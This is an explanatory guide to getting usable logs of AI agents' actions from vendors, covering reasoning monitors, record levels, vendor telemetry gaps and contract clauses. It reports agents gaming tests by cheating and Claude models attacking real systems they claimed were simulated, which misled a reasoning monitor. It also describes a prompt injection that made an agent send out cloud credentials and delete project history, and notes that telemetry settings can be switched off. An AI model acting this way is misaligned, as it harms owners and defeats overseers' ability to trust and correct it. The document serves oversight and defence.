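Using these scores to choose a vendor would be a mistake. Each format was scored on one worked example, written by hand to demonstrate the software, with placeholder data rather than production data. Solozobov, the only annotator, also developed the program and the list of seven properties. A field may be missing because of the example or the program's settings rather than the format, and real traces could score higher or lower. The list is more useful than the scores, because a customer can check a real trace from its own vendor against it in an afternoon.

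### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out intermediate reasoning (often called a chain of thought) before they act. A record of this reasoning can distinguish runs that look identical in every other record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates database failures. In two runs, the agent checks the same network component with the same command. In one run it is working through every layer in order, and in the other it has noticed a telling error code. The tool calls are the same, so only a record of the reasoning could show that the agent was following different plans.

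Reasoning also helps detect misconduct. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch cheating on coding tasks far more effectively than one that reads only actions and outputs.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on more recent models. They collected 3,632 runs in which agents passed a task's automated tests by cheating, for example with a program that contained no real logic, and compared them with 2,352 legitimate runs. GPT-5.4 then rated how suspicious each run looked. With the agents' full reasoning included, it caught 82% of the cheating runs at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of the legitimate ones. With only the tool calls and their results, it caught 44%.

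Suppose 100 of a customer's 10,000 runs involve misconduct of this kind. At the same setting, the monitor would catch about 82 of them with the reasoning and 44 without it. Either way, someone would also have to review 495 false alarms. The real figures could be quite different, because the researchers prompted the agents to look for ways to cheat, and agents that misbehave without such a prompt may write about it less openly.

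An agent's reasoning can also mislead the people and programs that read it. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises that they had been told were simulated. In July 2026 it concluded, largely from the models' written reasoning, that they had believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later withdrew that conclusion as too strong. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers re-ran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the surroundings were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

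Anthropic also tested whether new monitors that read models' reasoning after the event would have caught these incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated claims led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. But in another incident, the reasoning showed that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company and assumed, almost without question, that the company was within the scope of the exercise. The list of attacks alone would not have revealed this.

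It seems best to treat an agent's written reasoning as a claim to check against other records. Vispute and Kadam propose comparing the agent's account with tool calls logged by separate software. In their example, an agent reports searching in the Montreal region, but its request specifies Ashburn. The comparison reveals the discrepancy but not why the agent gave the wrong region.

### What a customer can judge without the reasoning

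A vendor may have defensible grounds for withholding an agent's reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, leaves reasoning out, arguing that it varies between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may fall under a model provider's contractual ban on logging. The design instead records the action the model proposed, with the tool's name and arguments.

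The decision content that mattered so much in *TelemetrySuffBench* is the option the agent selected, such as a client number. A vendor can supply it without revealing any of the model's reasoning. With the request, the selected options, the tool arguments and results, and the effect records, a customer can still answer the first four questions in most cases.

It can also answer much of the fifth. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to summarise recent software issues and update the documentation. One issue contains hidden instructions from an attacker, and the agent reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside address and deletes the project's history. The log contains only ordinary-looking tool calls. A reviewer who also has the original request can see that summarising issues does not require cloud credentials,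 and the text of the issue shows where the instructions came from.

Without an agent's reasoning, reviewers will find it much harder to tell a mistake from a deliberate workaround, or to spot misbehaviour that resembles normal work. When Bercovich and colleagues kept the agents' reasoning but removed explicit mentions of cheating, detection fell most for methods that closely imitated legitimate solutions. A reviewer who has no reasoning to read can conclude that an agent acted outside its task, but should leave open why it did so.

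### Three levels of record

Few customers can afford to collect everything about every agent, and they may not have the right to store it. Nian and colleagues recommend thresholds that depend on the deployment, and an agent's permissions are a practical basis for setting them. Each level in the table below includes the records of the level above it.

| Level | What the customer can establish | Minimum records | Permissions that require it |
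|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The agent exists, is switched on and has run | Identifier, owner, version, permissions, date of last run | Reads public or routine internal material; a person checks the output before using it |
| Activity | What the agent did in each run, when and for whom | Run and step identifiers, time, requesting user, account, tool, object, status, blocked attempts; effect records from the systems it uses | Reads confidential data, or makes internal changes that are easy to reverse |
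| Reconstruction | How a result came about and who authorised it | Request and instructions, retrieved material, option chosen at each step, tool arguments and results, approvals with their scope, old and new values, versions of the model and policy | Sends material outside the company, moves money, deletes data, changes access rights or runs code |

The agent's most powerful permission should determine its level, even if the agent rarely uses that permission. An assistant that can issue refunds needs reconstruction records from its first day, because nobody can create them after a payment is disputed.

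The activity level includes blocked attempts because they can change the meaning of later actions. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose first email fails a policy check. The agent changes the text, tries again and receives human approval. If the log contains only the second attempt, a reviewer cannot tell whether the email passed the first time or the agent was trying to get around the policy. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) likewise recommends recording rejected and escalated attempts.

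For reconstruction, at least one relevant record should come from a system that the agent cannot write to, such as a mail gateway. This applies even when log entries are digitally signed. Signatures can show that nobody has altered an entry, but as Zhao and colleagues note, no field in a log reveals an event that was never recorded.

The specification should also set how quickly records must arrive. Records of which agents exist usually need only a daily update. Activity records should arrive within hours, and reconstruction records soon enough for somebody to stop the agent before it repeats a harmful action, which may mean within minutes for an agent that makes payments. No study has established the right limits, so a customer has to set them according to how quickly each agent could cause damage.

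Reconstruction records also create a privacy risk, because prompts and tool results can contain client data, employees' messages and passwords. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends keeping action records minimal and matching access and retention to each role. A manager may need only the important steps, while an investigator needs the full trace of one run. It is sensible to store prompts and tool results separately from the metadata, restrict access to them and delete them sooner.

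The invoice agent needs reconstruction records because it sends email to clients. Its register entry lists a mail log and a weekly activity report from the vendor, but no trace. The mail log is a good effect record, but the report arrives too late to stop a series of misdirected invoices, and without a trace the company could not find out at which step the agent chose the wrong client. While it tries to get a trace from the vendor, the company could withdraw the agent's permission to send email and have it leave drafts for an employee to check, in which case activity records would be enough.

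## What vendors supply and where it falls short

The company with the invoice agent wants a trace from its vendor. It should first check whether the vendor already offers one, because vendors added many kinds of record during 2026. Customers often have to switch these records on, buy a higher plan or download them within a few weeks, so a company may lack records it could have had.

### Records the vendor keeps and records the agent sends

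Records of an agent's work usually reach the customer by one of two routes. In the first, the vendor stores the records on its servers, and the customer's software downloads them through an API. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes such a store for the Claude Enterprise plan. The store covers Claude Code and Cowork, an agent for general office work, among other products. Anthropic assembles each transcript from the requests that reach its model, so nobody has to install anything on the user's computer. The transcript contains the user's prompts, Claude's replies, the tool calls and the text the tools returned.

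The second route is telemetry. Events go to a collector, a server that receives records for the customer, while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains how to set this up for Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* covers Cowork. In Cowork, each event carries an identifier for the prompt that triggered it, so the customer can gather the records of what Claude did in response to one request.

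The transcript and the telemetry provide different information about the same session. The transcript has fuller content, with up to 10,000 bytes of each tool input and result by default and about a megabyte on request. It never includes the model's reasoning, the tool definitions or the system prompt (the software's standing instructions to the model). The telemetry has folder paths and token costs, and for Cowork it shows whether a user approved an action or existing permissions allowed it automatically. A customer that wants to reconstruct a decision and see who approved it will probably need both.

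OpenAI also uses both routes for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Governance* lists prompts, responses, users, times and models among the data that customers can export from its servers, but does not mention tool calls. OpenAI delivers its compliance logs as files with a delay of minutes, according to its *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*. The telemetry settings of the terminal version, listed in Vaughan's *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (2026), by default send metrics to the analytics service Statsig rather than the customer's collector, and do not send logs or traces anywhere. According to *OpenAI Compliance Logs*, Speakeasy's documentation for a product that imports the logs, Codex tasks in OpenAI's cloud send no telemetry from the user's device, so the compliance logs are the only source for their token use.

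Some logs record only who did what and when. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, its Activity Feed includes sign-ins, new chats and file uploads, but no prompts or replies. GitHub has a similar audit log for Copilot, its coding assistant. In July 2026, GitHub added a preview of agent session streaming, which also supplies prompts, responses and tool calls (*Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026).

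Microsoft divides its records between two products. Records from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, go to Purview, a compliance product. Records from agents that customers build or bring in go to Defender through Agent 365. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) explains this arrangement from the perspective of a security firm that has to set it up.

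The table compares the records for agents from these four companies. The dates matter because the products change almost monthly. Where the table has a dash, customers should ask the vendor. Customers of Google's Gemini or Salesforce's Agentforce can ask their vendors the same questions.

| Agent and record | Source and date | Contents | Default | Route and delay | Kept for | Licence | Stated exclusions |
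|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise, compliance logs | OpenAI, June 2026; OpenAI, December 2025 | Content of conversations; metadata on sign-ins and administrators' actions | Available with the plan; customer must download them | Log files, within minutes | 30 days | Enterprise or Edu | Deleted data |
| Codex, compliance logs | OpenAI, May 2026 | Content of prompts and responses; metadata on user, time and model | Available for use through a ChatGPT account | Export; the separate usage dashboard can lag by 12 hours | Up to 30 days | Enterprise or Edu | Use with an API key |
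| Codex, telemetry | Vaughan, April 2026; Speakeasy, undated | Log events and traces; text of prompts optional | Off | Stream to the customer's collector | Customer decides | – | Tasks in OpenAI's cloud |
| Claude, Activity Feed | Anthropic, October 2026 | Metadata on sign-ins, chats, files and administrators' actions | Off until the customer enables the API | API, within one minute | 6 years | Enterprise, or an eligible developer account | Prompts and replies; activity before the API was on |
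| Claude Code and Cowork, transcripts | Anthropic, November 2026 | Content of prompts, replies, tool calls and results | Off until the customer enables the API | API, typically within minutes for sessions on users' computers | 6 years by default for sessions on users' computers | Enterprise | Claude Code in the cloud, with an API key or through another cloud provider |
| Claude Code and Cowork, telemetry | Anthropic and Anthropic, November 2026 | Metadata on prompts, tools, approvals and costs; content optional | Off | Stream to the customer's collector during the session | Customer decides | Team or Enterprise for Cowork | Content of Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone |
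| GitHub Copilot and its hosted agent, audit log | GitHub, August 2026 | Metadata on settings, licences and agents' actions on GitHub's website | On | Website or stream | 180 days | Copilot Business or Enterprise | Prompts and other data from local sessions |
| GitHub Copilot and its hosted agent, session records | GitHub, July 2026, preview | Content of prompts, responses and tool calls | Off | Stream or API | 48 hours through the API; customer decides for the stream | Enterprise Cloud with managed users | Text beyond 1 MB per record |
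| Microsoft 365 Copilot, Purview audit log | Microsoft, undated | Users' interactions, files and other resources used, administrators' changes | On if the customer has auditing on | Purview | 180 days by default | Audit (Standard) | – |
| Agents in Agent 365 | Scalzi, November 2026 | Agent activity; excerpts of prompts optional | Customer must switch on several settings | Defender and Microsoft's log system, Sentinel | – | Agent 365 add-on or the E7 plan | Other vendors' cloud agents, unless built with Microsoft's toolkit |

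Retention varies far more than the other entries, from 48 hours to six years. Even transcripts kept for six years show only what passed between the agent and its model, and Anthropic warns that they do not show what happened on the device. If Claude Code starts a script that deletes files and the script returns only "done", the transcript will contain the command and the word "done", but no record of the deletions.

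### Content that customers have to switch on

With default settings, a customer could see that Claude Code ran a command for three seconds, but not whether the command listed a folder or deleted it. Customers can separately turn on recording of the user's prompt, the tool's arguments and the tool's output. GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring* describes a similar default for Copilot, whose telemetry leaves out prompts, responses and tool arguments.

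The metadata-only default protects privacy, since the content can be sensitive and Anthropic's transcripts don't mask any of it, including passwords. But metadata alone is a poor basis for an investigation, as Zhu and Pu found when they asked models to trace failures to their origin.

Even with content switched on, traces can omit tool output. Claude Code's tracing records a tool's output only after the call succeeds, so a call that ends in an error is marked as failed but has no output event. Some tools never produce an output event, and those that edit or write files need two of the switches. Customers should therefore check a real trace from each important tool before assuming that the setting does what its name suggests.

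Defaults can also change between versions. Current versions of Claude's desktop program send only metadata for Cowork unless the customer's device policy requests content. Some older versions sent prompts, replies and tool inputs if no policy was set. A company that has set no policy and runs a mix of these versions could receive full conversations from one employee and only metadata from another.

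The policy doesn't cover every sensitive field. According to Anthropic, Cowork's events include the paths of folders a user connects, whatever the content setting, and normally the user's email address. A path that names a client or a legal case can reveal something confidential. The customer has to filter these fields at its own collector.

### Sessions missing from the central log

GitHub's audit log shows what Copilot's agents do on GitHub's website, such as opening a pull request (a proposed change to code). According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, the log identifies the person who initiated each action and any agent session behind it. The log does not include prompts that a developer types into Copilot on a laptop, so a customer could have a complete record of a pull request but no record of the local work that produced it.

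In August 2026, GitHub's page on the audit log still said that customers needed a custom solution for local sessions. It suggested hooks, small programs that run at set points in an agent's work and can send events to the customer's own log. The July preview had already made this unnecessary for some customers, because it delivers session data from the terminal, the main code editors and the cloud. It is available only to enterprises with managed users, whose GitHub accounts the enterprise creates and controls. Eligible customers that read only the audit log page might have built a custom solution they did not need.

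The new session records are also awkward to combine with the audit log. Each record has fields for the user, the time and a request identifier, but none for the agent session identifier that appears in the audit log. Unless the session identifier appears in the text of the request, the customer has to match records to log entries by user and time, which is unreliable if one person runs several agents at once.

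Anthropic's records of Cowork had a more serious gap. MintMCP, which sells monitoring software, reports in *Claude Cowork audit logging gap* that Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API and data exports originally omitted Cowork activity. Anthropic advised customers not to use Cowork for regulated work. In 2026 it closed most of the gap with the transcripts announced in its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*.

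The transcripts still exclude Claude Code's cloud sessions. This is easy to miss because Anthropic includes Cowork's cloud sessions and calls them "remote sessions", but it does not count Claude Code's cloud sessions as remote. Customers can get telemetry from Claude Code in the cloud, though, and one set of settings on Anthropic's servers can cover most of these sessions as well as users' computers.

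Whether a session reaches the central log can also depend on how the user signs in. Anthropic captures a Claude Code session if the developer uses a Claude Enterprise account, but not if they use an API key or reach the model through Amazon Bedrock. Codex has the same problem with API keys. If 30 of 200 developers using Claude Code sign in with API keys, the log could be complete for the other 170 and give no indication that the 30 exist.

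According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company deals with this internally by requiring staff to sign in to Codex through ChatGPT and restricting Codex to its own workspace. This makes the activity available in its compliance logs. Customers can do the same, and it is probably the cheapest improvement for those that already pay for the logs. Developers with automated jobs that need API keys will still require another source of records.

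A failed search does not show that a session never existed. Anthropic returns the same "not found" message if the session never existed, belongs to an organisation that the customer's key cannot access, has passed its retention period, or was covered by an agreement that Anthropic retains no data. An investigator needs to rule out the last three explanations before concluding that an employee did not use the agent.

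Summary figures can also hide a gap. Until August 2026, Copilot's usage metrics effectively combined all agent activity into one total, so a customer could not separate GitHub's own agent from third-party agents. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* (2026) describes separate entries for each recognised third-party agent, with a permanent identifier. These entries show how often people used an agent but not what it did, so they would satisfy little beyond the existence level.

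### Records that expire before anyone needs them

OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days and tells customers that want a longer history to download the logs continuously and keep their own copies. A client may take six weeks to notice that it received somebody else's invoice. If the invoice agent's vendor also kept records for only 30 days, the relevant trace would already be gone.

The API for Copilot's new session records returns only the last 48 hours. If a customer's download program stops working at 6 p.m. on Friday and someone repairs it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the API will reach back only to 9 a.m. on Saturday. The records from the first 15 hours of the breakdown will be lost unless the customer also has the stream. GitHub's list of agent sessions covers only the last 24 hours, while the audit log goes back 180 days, according to GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise*.

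Anthropic's six-year retention period covers only activity after the customer enables the Compliance API, so enabling it after an incident would be too late to capture what happened. If somebody switches the API off, the log records the switch, but most activity during the interruption is permanently lost. For organisations that have set up Claude for US health data rules, Anthropic keeps records of sessions on users' computers for only 30 days.

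Long sessions on users' computers lose their earliest records first. Anthropic applies the retention period to each call to the model, not to the whole session, and moves the session's start date forward as old calls expire. A session could therefore look complete to an investigator even though the original request is missing. Extending the retention period later does not restore expired calls.

Records can also stop because the vendor replaces the interface. In March 2026 OpenAI introduced a new system for conversation logs and said it would remove the old one on 5 June. A customer whose software still used the old system would have stopped receiving conversations once it was removed, even if the customer had changed no settings. Somebody needs to read the vendor's notices about interfaces as well as those about new agents.

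### Records that require a dearer licence

Customers on Claude's Team plan can receive Cowork telemetry, but they need the Enterprise plan for transcripts. Public-sector organisations cannot use the Compliance API even on an Enterprise plan, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. Companies that build their own software on Claude can use the Activity Feed. The Compliance API gives them no conversation content, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, but they can log the calls themselves.

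Microsoft includes the audit records for Microsoft 365 Copilot in its standard auditing service, but Defender's monitoring of other agents may require the Agent 365 add-on or the more comprehensive E7 plan. GitHub's session records require Enterprise Cloud with managed users, and moving to managed users affects how every developer signs in. Buyers should find out which plan includes the records before they compare prices, because a cheaper agent may cost more once the company adds the plan needed to monitor it.

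A licence also may not turn on any monitoring by itself. Scalzi's instructions for Defender include enabling the connection to Agent 365, connecting the Microsoft 365 services that supply supporting logs, and turning on the collection of evidence from prompts. Microsoft says it redacts sensitive information from this evidence, which Scalzi reports with some scepticism. A company that bought Agent 365 without completing the setup could easily overestimate how much it was monitoring.

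### Agents visible only through the vendor's toolkit

Agent 365 can monitor agents from other companies, but a cloud agent made outside Microsoft's platforms has to include the Agent 365 software development kit (SDK). Developers build this code into their own product, so a customer cannot add it to a vendor's agent. If the accounting company does not include the SDK, the invoice agent will not send its activity to Defender.

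Agent 365's registry can list an agent that sends no records of its activity, so a customer can easily overlook that they still need a way to monitor it.

Programs on employees' computers are an exception. One Defender setting can monitor Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app through hooks that these programs provide. Another inspects network requests from agents without such hooks. In November 2026, both settings were available only in a test version of Defender, and Scalzi recommended trying them on a few devices first.

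Defender does not monitor Microsoft 365 Copilot through Agent 365, because Microsoft operates Copilot as an assistant and does not treat it as an agent the customer built. Copilot's records stay in Purview, although customers can import them into Sentinel. Agents that employees build on top of Copilot do belong to Agent 365, so anyone investigating both needs to know this distinction before searching for records.

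### Who can switch recording off

Telemetry settings for a coding agent are often stored in a file or variable on the developer's computer, so developers may be able to switch off the records of their own work, redirect them or remove their content. Most people who change these settings probably have an innocent reason, such as fixing a slow program. But whatever the reason, the monitoring team sees only that the records have stopped, which also happens when a developer is on holiday.

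Administrator-imposed settings move this control from the user to the company, which delivers them through its device management system or the user's work account. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026) describes a strong version, in which an administrator can set where Copilot's telemetry goes, whether it includes prompts and tool content, and whether developers may change that choice. The administrator's settings always override the user's.

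When an administrator sets the collector's address, Claude Code removes any conflicting address that a developer has set. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could still divert one type of record by giving it its own address. Even in later versions, a developer can switch off the logs, metrics or traces unless the administrator has also locked the separate setting for each one. Without those locks, the settings in a project folder can also switch them off, so a developer might stop the logs by accident when opening a project.

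For Codex, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. OpenAI's example puts telemetry among the defaults. Codex restores the managed defaults the next time it starts, so a user could turn off recording for one session and the configuration would look correct after the restart.

Requirements that come from OpenAI's cloud can also fail to apply. Codex first looks for a valid copy on the computer, then tries to download one. If both fail, it continues without the requirements. OpenAI calls this system "best-effort", which is reasonable for a developer who needs to work offline but weaker than "requirement" suggests. Requirements installed through device management do not depend on that download.

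Settings on a laptop also do not reach agents in the cloud. Anthropic can send telemetry settings from its servers to most Claude Code cloud sessions, but sessions that employees start through Slack need their own configuration. For Cowork's cloud sessions, the collector must be reachable from the public internet, and its address must meet several rules. An administrator can save an address that breaks these rules, and the cloud sessions will then send no events. The gap may be hard to notice because Cowork sessions on laptops may continue to send events to that address and fill the monitoring screen with recent records.

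### A field test of five coding agents

The table relies entirely on documentation, most of it written by the vendors, which can be wrong. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) reports a field test of Claude Code, Claude Cowork, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Kovrr gave the agents the same task, recorded six sessions with an OpenTelemetry collector and examined the telemetry it received. Kovrr sells a product that compares agents' telemetry with other records, so it benefits if customers conclude that telemetry is not enough.

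Some results were favourable to the vendors. Four of the five agents recorded the shell commands they ran and the output. Codex alone produced 2.7 MB of data on a four-step task. Kovrr argues that ordinary security tools cannot supply this information, since a network monitor captures only encrypted traffic to the model provider. It acknowledges that it did not test those tools and that good monitoring of the computer itself would supply some of the missing information.

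The records were much harder to compare across vendors. Depending on the agent, between 5% and 100% of the named fields in its spans used OpenTelemetry's shared vocabulary for AI. One agent reported its token count under the standard name, and another used a shorter name of its own. A search for the standard name would return nothing from the second agent and give no error message.

Following the standard did not make a record more complete. Copilot CLI followed it most closely but recorded no approvals, while the other four agents recorded approvals in non-standard fields. Gemini CLI also distinguished approvals given by a person from automatic ones, so its record is more useful than Copilot's to a customer that wants to know who authorised an action.

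In testing, Copilot CLI and Cowork did not always behave as documented. Copilot CLI's documentation said it would disable its telemetry if the only available connection was unencrypted. Instead, it exported 407 KB over such a connection, including the content of prompts, and logged no warning. Cowork's documentation said it included prompts by default. One version did, but another removed them under the same administrator configuration.

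The test covered six sessions across five agents, so only one agent ran twice. It can show that something happened but not how often it happens, and the percentages could change with another task or a new version. The two failures are better evidence, because one counterexample is enough to show that a documented safeguard does not always work.

Anthropic's November documentation helps explain the Cowork result. It states that some older desktop versions sent content by default and that sessions started on the web or a phone carry only metadata. It also describes a device policy for controlling content, a setting Kovrr had not found in August. This makes the reported difference between versions more credible, but a vendor's explanation does not confirm it as a second test would.

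Another of Kovrr's criticisms has some independent support. Kovrr cites an outside examination of Copilot's audit log that found no local sessions, prompts, responses or local tool calls. GitHub also describes the log as lacking local sessions and prompts. A customer can easily check the Copilot encryption result with one test computer, harmless prompts and an unencrypted collector.

Kovrr did not test administrator-imposed settings, so the evidence that users cannot override them comes from the vendors. No agent in the test tried to avoid being recorded. All five agents read their telemetry settings from a file or variable the developer controls. This suggests that an agent with access to those settings could interfere with them, but the test does not show whether one would.

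### The files missing from Copilot's audit log

Central logs can have faults that checking their settings won't reveal. In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log omitted some files that Copilot had used. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes the fault as missing details in the audit entries for files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document storage service. Someone could get Copilot to open a file and use its contents without the usual details appearing in the log.

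"Copilot broke your audit log", an article by Zack Korman published on 19 August 2025, described the problem publicly. Microsoft corrected the fault. The gap is worrying for customers because it was inside entries that did arrive, so counting the entries or checking that the log was still active would not have exposed it. To find it, a customer would have needed a separate record of which files Copilot had opened and a reason to compare that record with the log.

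## Obtaining more through contracts and law

If a vendor offers no trace, or its trace leaves out fields the customer needs, changing the settings won't help. The customer has to negotiate for the records or find a law that entitles it to them. For most companies the contract matters more, because few laws require vendors to give customers any agent records.

### Terms to ask for

A general promise of "access to logs" is too vague, since the invoice agent's vendor could satisfy it with the weekly activity report it already sends. The contract should name the events and fields the vendor must supply. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a good starting point. This report on AI safety research, which has a companion report on managing agents, recommends that agent developers record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including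 the plans an agent rejected. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors, so a vendor would find it hard to dismiss the list as unusual. Customers should add failed and blocked attempts, which vendors' default records can omit.

A contract that names an open format such as OpenTelemetry can also fix the field names in an annex, because agents that export the format may still use their own. It is usually better for the vendor to send the records to the customer's own storage than for the customer to fetch them, because the customer then decides how long to keep them and still has them if the contract ends badly. The vendor should keep a copy too, in case that storage is down when the records arrive. The contract should also fix the price of the records for its full term, or the vendor could move them to a more expensive plan after a year.

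For notice and testing, customers can borrow from the AI clause that the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for US federal agencies, issued in September 2026. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, goes through the clause paragraph by paragraph. Before a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the government try the successor alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. A customer can use that time to check that its records still arrive. The contractor must also report any material change that degrades performance or weakens safeguards, within seven days of identifying it. Zava points out that the change may already have taken effect by then, so the report is not advance warning.

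Notice periods have to allow for the vendor's own suppliers. If the accounting company rents its model, it can't give more warning than it gets from the model provider. GSA's clause deals with this by requiring contractors to pass on a model provider's notice within five business days. Zava reports a recent case in which Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice, telling them on 30 September 2026 that one of its Claude models would retire on 30 November.

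Vendors should have to notify customers of missing records as well as harmful actions. They should also have to report faults they discover at other customers, because a single customer may never spot them in its own records. The vendor can warn everyone affected without naming any customer.

Finally, the contract needs a remedy that the vendor will take seriously. For an agent that costs €2,000 a month, a 10% credit is €200, which may be less than the cost of a morning of an engineer's time. A right to suspend the agent and stop paying until the records resume is a much stronger remedy.

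### A sample clause

The following clause would suit the invoice agent. A lawyer would have to adapt it to the governing law and the rest of the contract.

> **Agent records**
>
> 1. **Content.** For every run of the Agent, the Supplier must deliver one record for each model call, tool call, approval, and failed or blocked attempt. Annex A lists the fields.
> 2. **Delivery.** The Supplier must send the records in OpenTelemetry format to storage that the Customer names. In each calendar month, all of a run's records must arrive within 15 minutes of the steps they describe for at least 99% of runs, and within 24 hours for all runs.
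> 3. **Counting.** In paragraph 2, "runs" means every run that appears in either party's records, including the Customer's mail log.
> 4. **Retention.** The Supplier must keep a copy of the records for seven months and resend missing records within two working days of a request.
> 5. **Price.** The subscription fee covers everything in this clause for the full term.
> 6. **Changes.** The Supplier must give 60 days' notice before it changes a field, format or interface, and 30 days' notice before it replaces the model or adds an agent function. New functions must stay off until the Customer switches them on. If a model provider gives the Supplier less notice, the Supplier must pass that notice on within five working days.
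> 7. **Incidents.** The Supplier must notify the Customer within 24 hours of discovering that records are missing, that the Agent has exceeded its permissions, or that a fault found elsewhere could affect the Customer. Within three working days of a request, it must release any content withheld under Annex B for the affected runs.
> 8. **Tests.** The Customer may carry out up to 300 test runs a month in its own account without notice.
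> 9. **Remedies.** The monthly fee falls by 15% for each month in which the Supplier misses either delivery target in paragraph 2. If the Agent runs for 24 hours and no records arrive, the Customer may suspend the Agent and all payment for it until the records resume. If the Supplier misses a target in two months out of any six, the Customer may end the contract and recover prepaid fees.
> 10. **Precedence.** This clause overrides the Supplier's online terms.

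Annex A would contain the run, step and parent-step identifiers, the times, the requesting user and the account used. It would also contain the versions of the agent, model and policy; each tool's name, arguments, result and status; and the scope of any approval. For this agent, it should include the client and invoice selected at each step and the list the agent selected them from. Annex B would define what the vendor may withhold.

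The figures are a matter of judgement. A fifteen-minute limit should be achievable, because OpenAI and Anthropic already supply some records within minutes. It would let somebody stop the agent before it misdirects a whole day's invoices. An agent that only drafts text for an employee to check could have a limit of a day.

Paragraph 3 is important but easy to leave out. If the vendor calculated the percentage from its own log, a run that left no record wouldn't count as missing, and the vendor could correctly report 100%. The mail log gives the customer a second count to compare with the vendor's.

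### Testing the clause before paying

The first full payment should depend on an acceptance test. Over ten working days, employees could give the agent 300 requests about invented clients whose email addresses belong to the company. Some would be requests that should fail or that the agent's permissions should block. Employees would note the time of each request, who made it and which emails should result, then compare their notes with the mail log and the vendor's records.

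The vendor passes this part if complete records arrive within 15 minutes for at least 297 of the 300 runs and within 24 hours for the rest. A vendor near this threshold may pass or fail by chance. If delays are independent across runs, a vendor that meets the 15-minute limit for 97% of runs has about a 2% chance of reaching 297, one that meets it for 99% has about a two-in-three chance, and one that meets it for 99.5% has about a 93% chance. A vendor at 99% may therefore reasonably ask for a second attempt. Spreading the runs over ten days reduces the risk that delays on a single morning decide the result.

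Complete records can still be useless to an investigator. For the second part of the test, someone swaps the email addresses of two clients in a test contact list, so that each receives the other's invoice. A colleague who knows only that a client has complained then tries to find the cause from the trace. Ten such cases with different faults would take about a day. If the colleague fails in more than two or three, the customer should go back to Annex A before signing.

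The last check is to delete one day's test records and ask the vendor to resend them. A company that first requests a resend after an incident may find that nobody at the vendor knows how to do it.

### Vendors' objections and possible compromises

Vendors can reasonably refuse some of these requests, because their instructions to the model and the model's written reasoning may contain trade secrets. GSA conceded a related point in June 2026, when its draft exempted trade secrets from contractors' documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

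A customer can usually let the vendor withhold its standing instructions and lose little, as long as the record still shows which option the agent selected at each step. The vendor can replace the instructions in the record with a version number and a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that changes whenever the text does. An investigator could then see, for example, that the instructions changed on the day the errors began, without being able to read them.

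Some investigations will need the withheld text. The vendor could encrypt it with a separate key for each run, put the encrypted copy in the customer's storage and deposit the keys with an independent third party. After an incident that meets the contract's definition, the third party would release the keys for the affected runs only. A fingerprint in the ordinary record would show whether the decrypted text was the original. Nobody can tell whether the encrypted copies are complete until somebody decrypts them, so the contract should let the customer decrypt a few test runs every quarter.

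The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the US government, raised a further objection with GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026). The Coalition said that companies that integrate another company's model into a product cannot compel the provider to disclose intermediate steps. This is a fair point about the model's hidden reasoning and about finished agents that a company merely resells. It applies much less to the accounting company, which can record what its own agent software does without needing anything from the model provider except, perhaps, permission under its licence.

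A vendor whose customers share servers may worry about revealing one customer's data to another. If the software labels each record with a customer identifier when creating it, the vendor can separate customers' records automatically. Inspections carry a greater risk, because an inspector on a shared system may see other customers' information. An independent auditor can examine the shared parts of the system and report only what concerns the customer.

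The cost of storage is a weak objection to providing records. Even if each of the invoice agent's 1,800 monthly sessions produced 27 MB of telemetry, ten times what Codex produced in Kovrr's test, seven months of records would take up about 340 GB and cost roughly ten dollars a month to keep at common cloud storage prices. Keeping them in a searchable security system would cost far more, and building and supporting an export would cost more still. A customer could offer to provide the storage and pay once for developing the export. It should resist a charge per record, which would give its finance department a reason to switch off monitoring.

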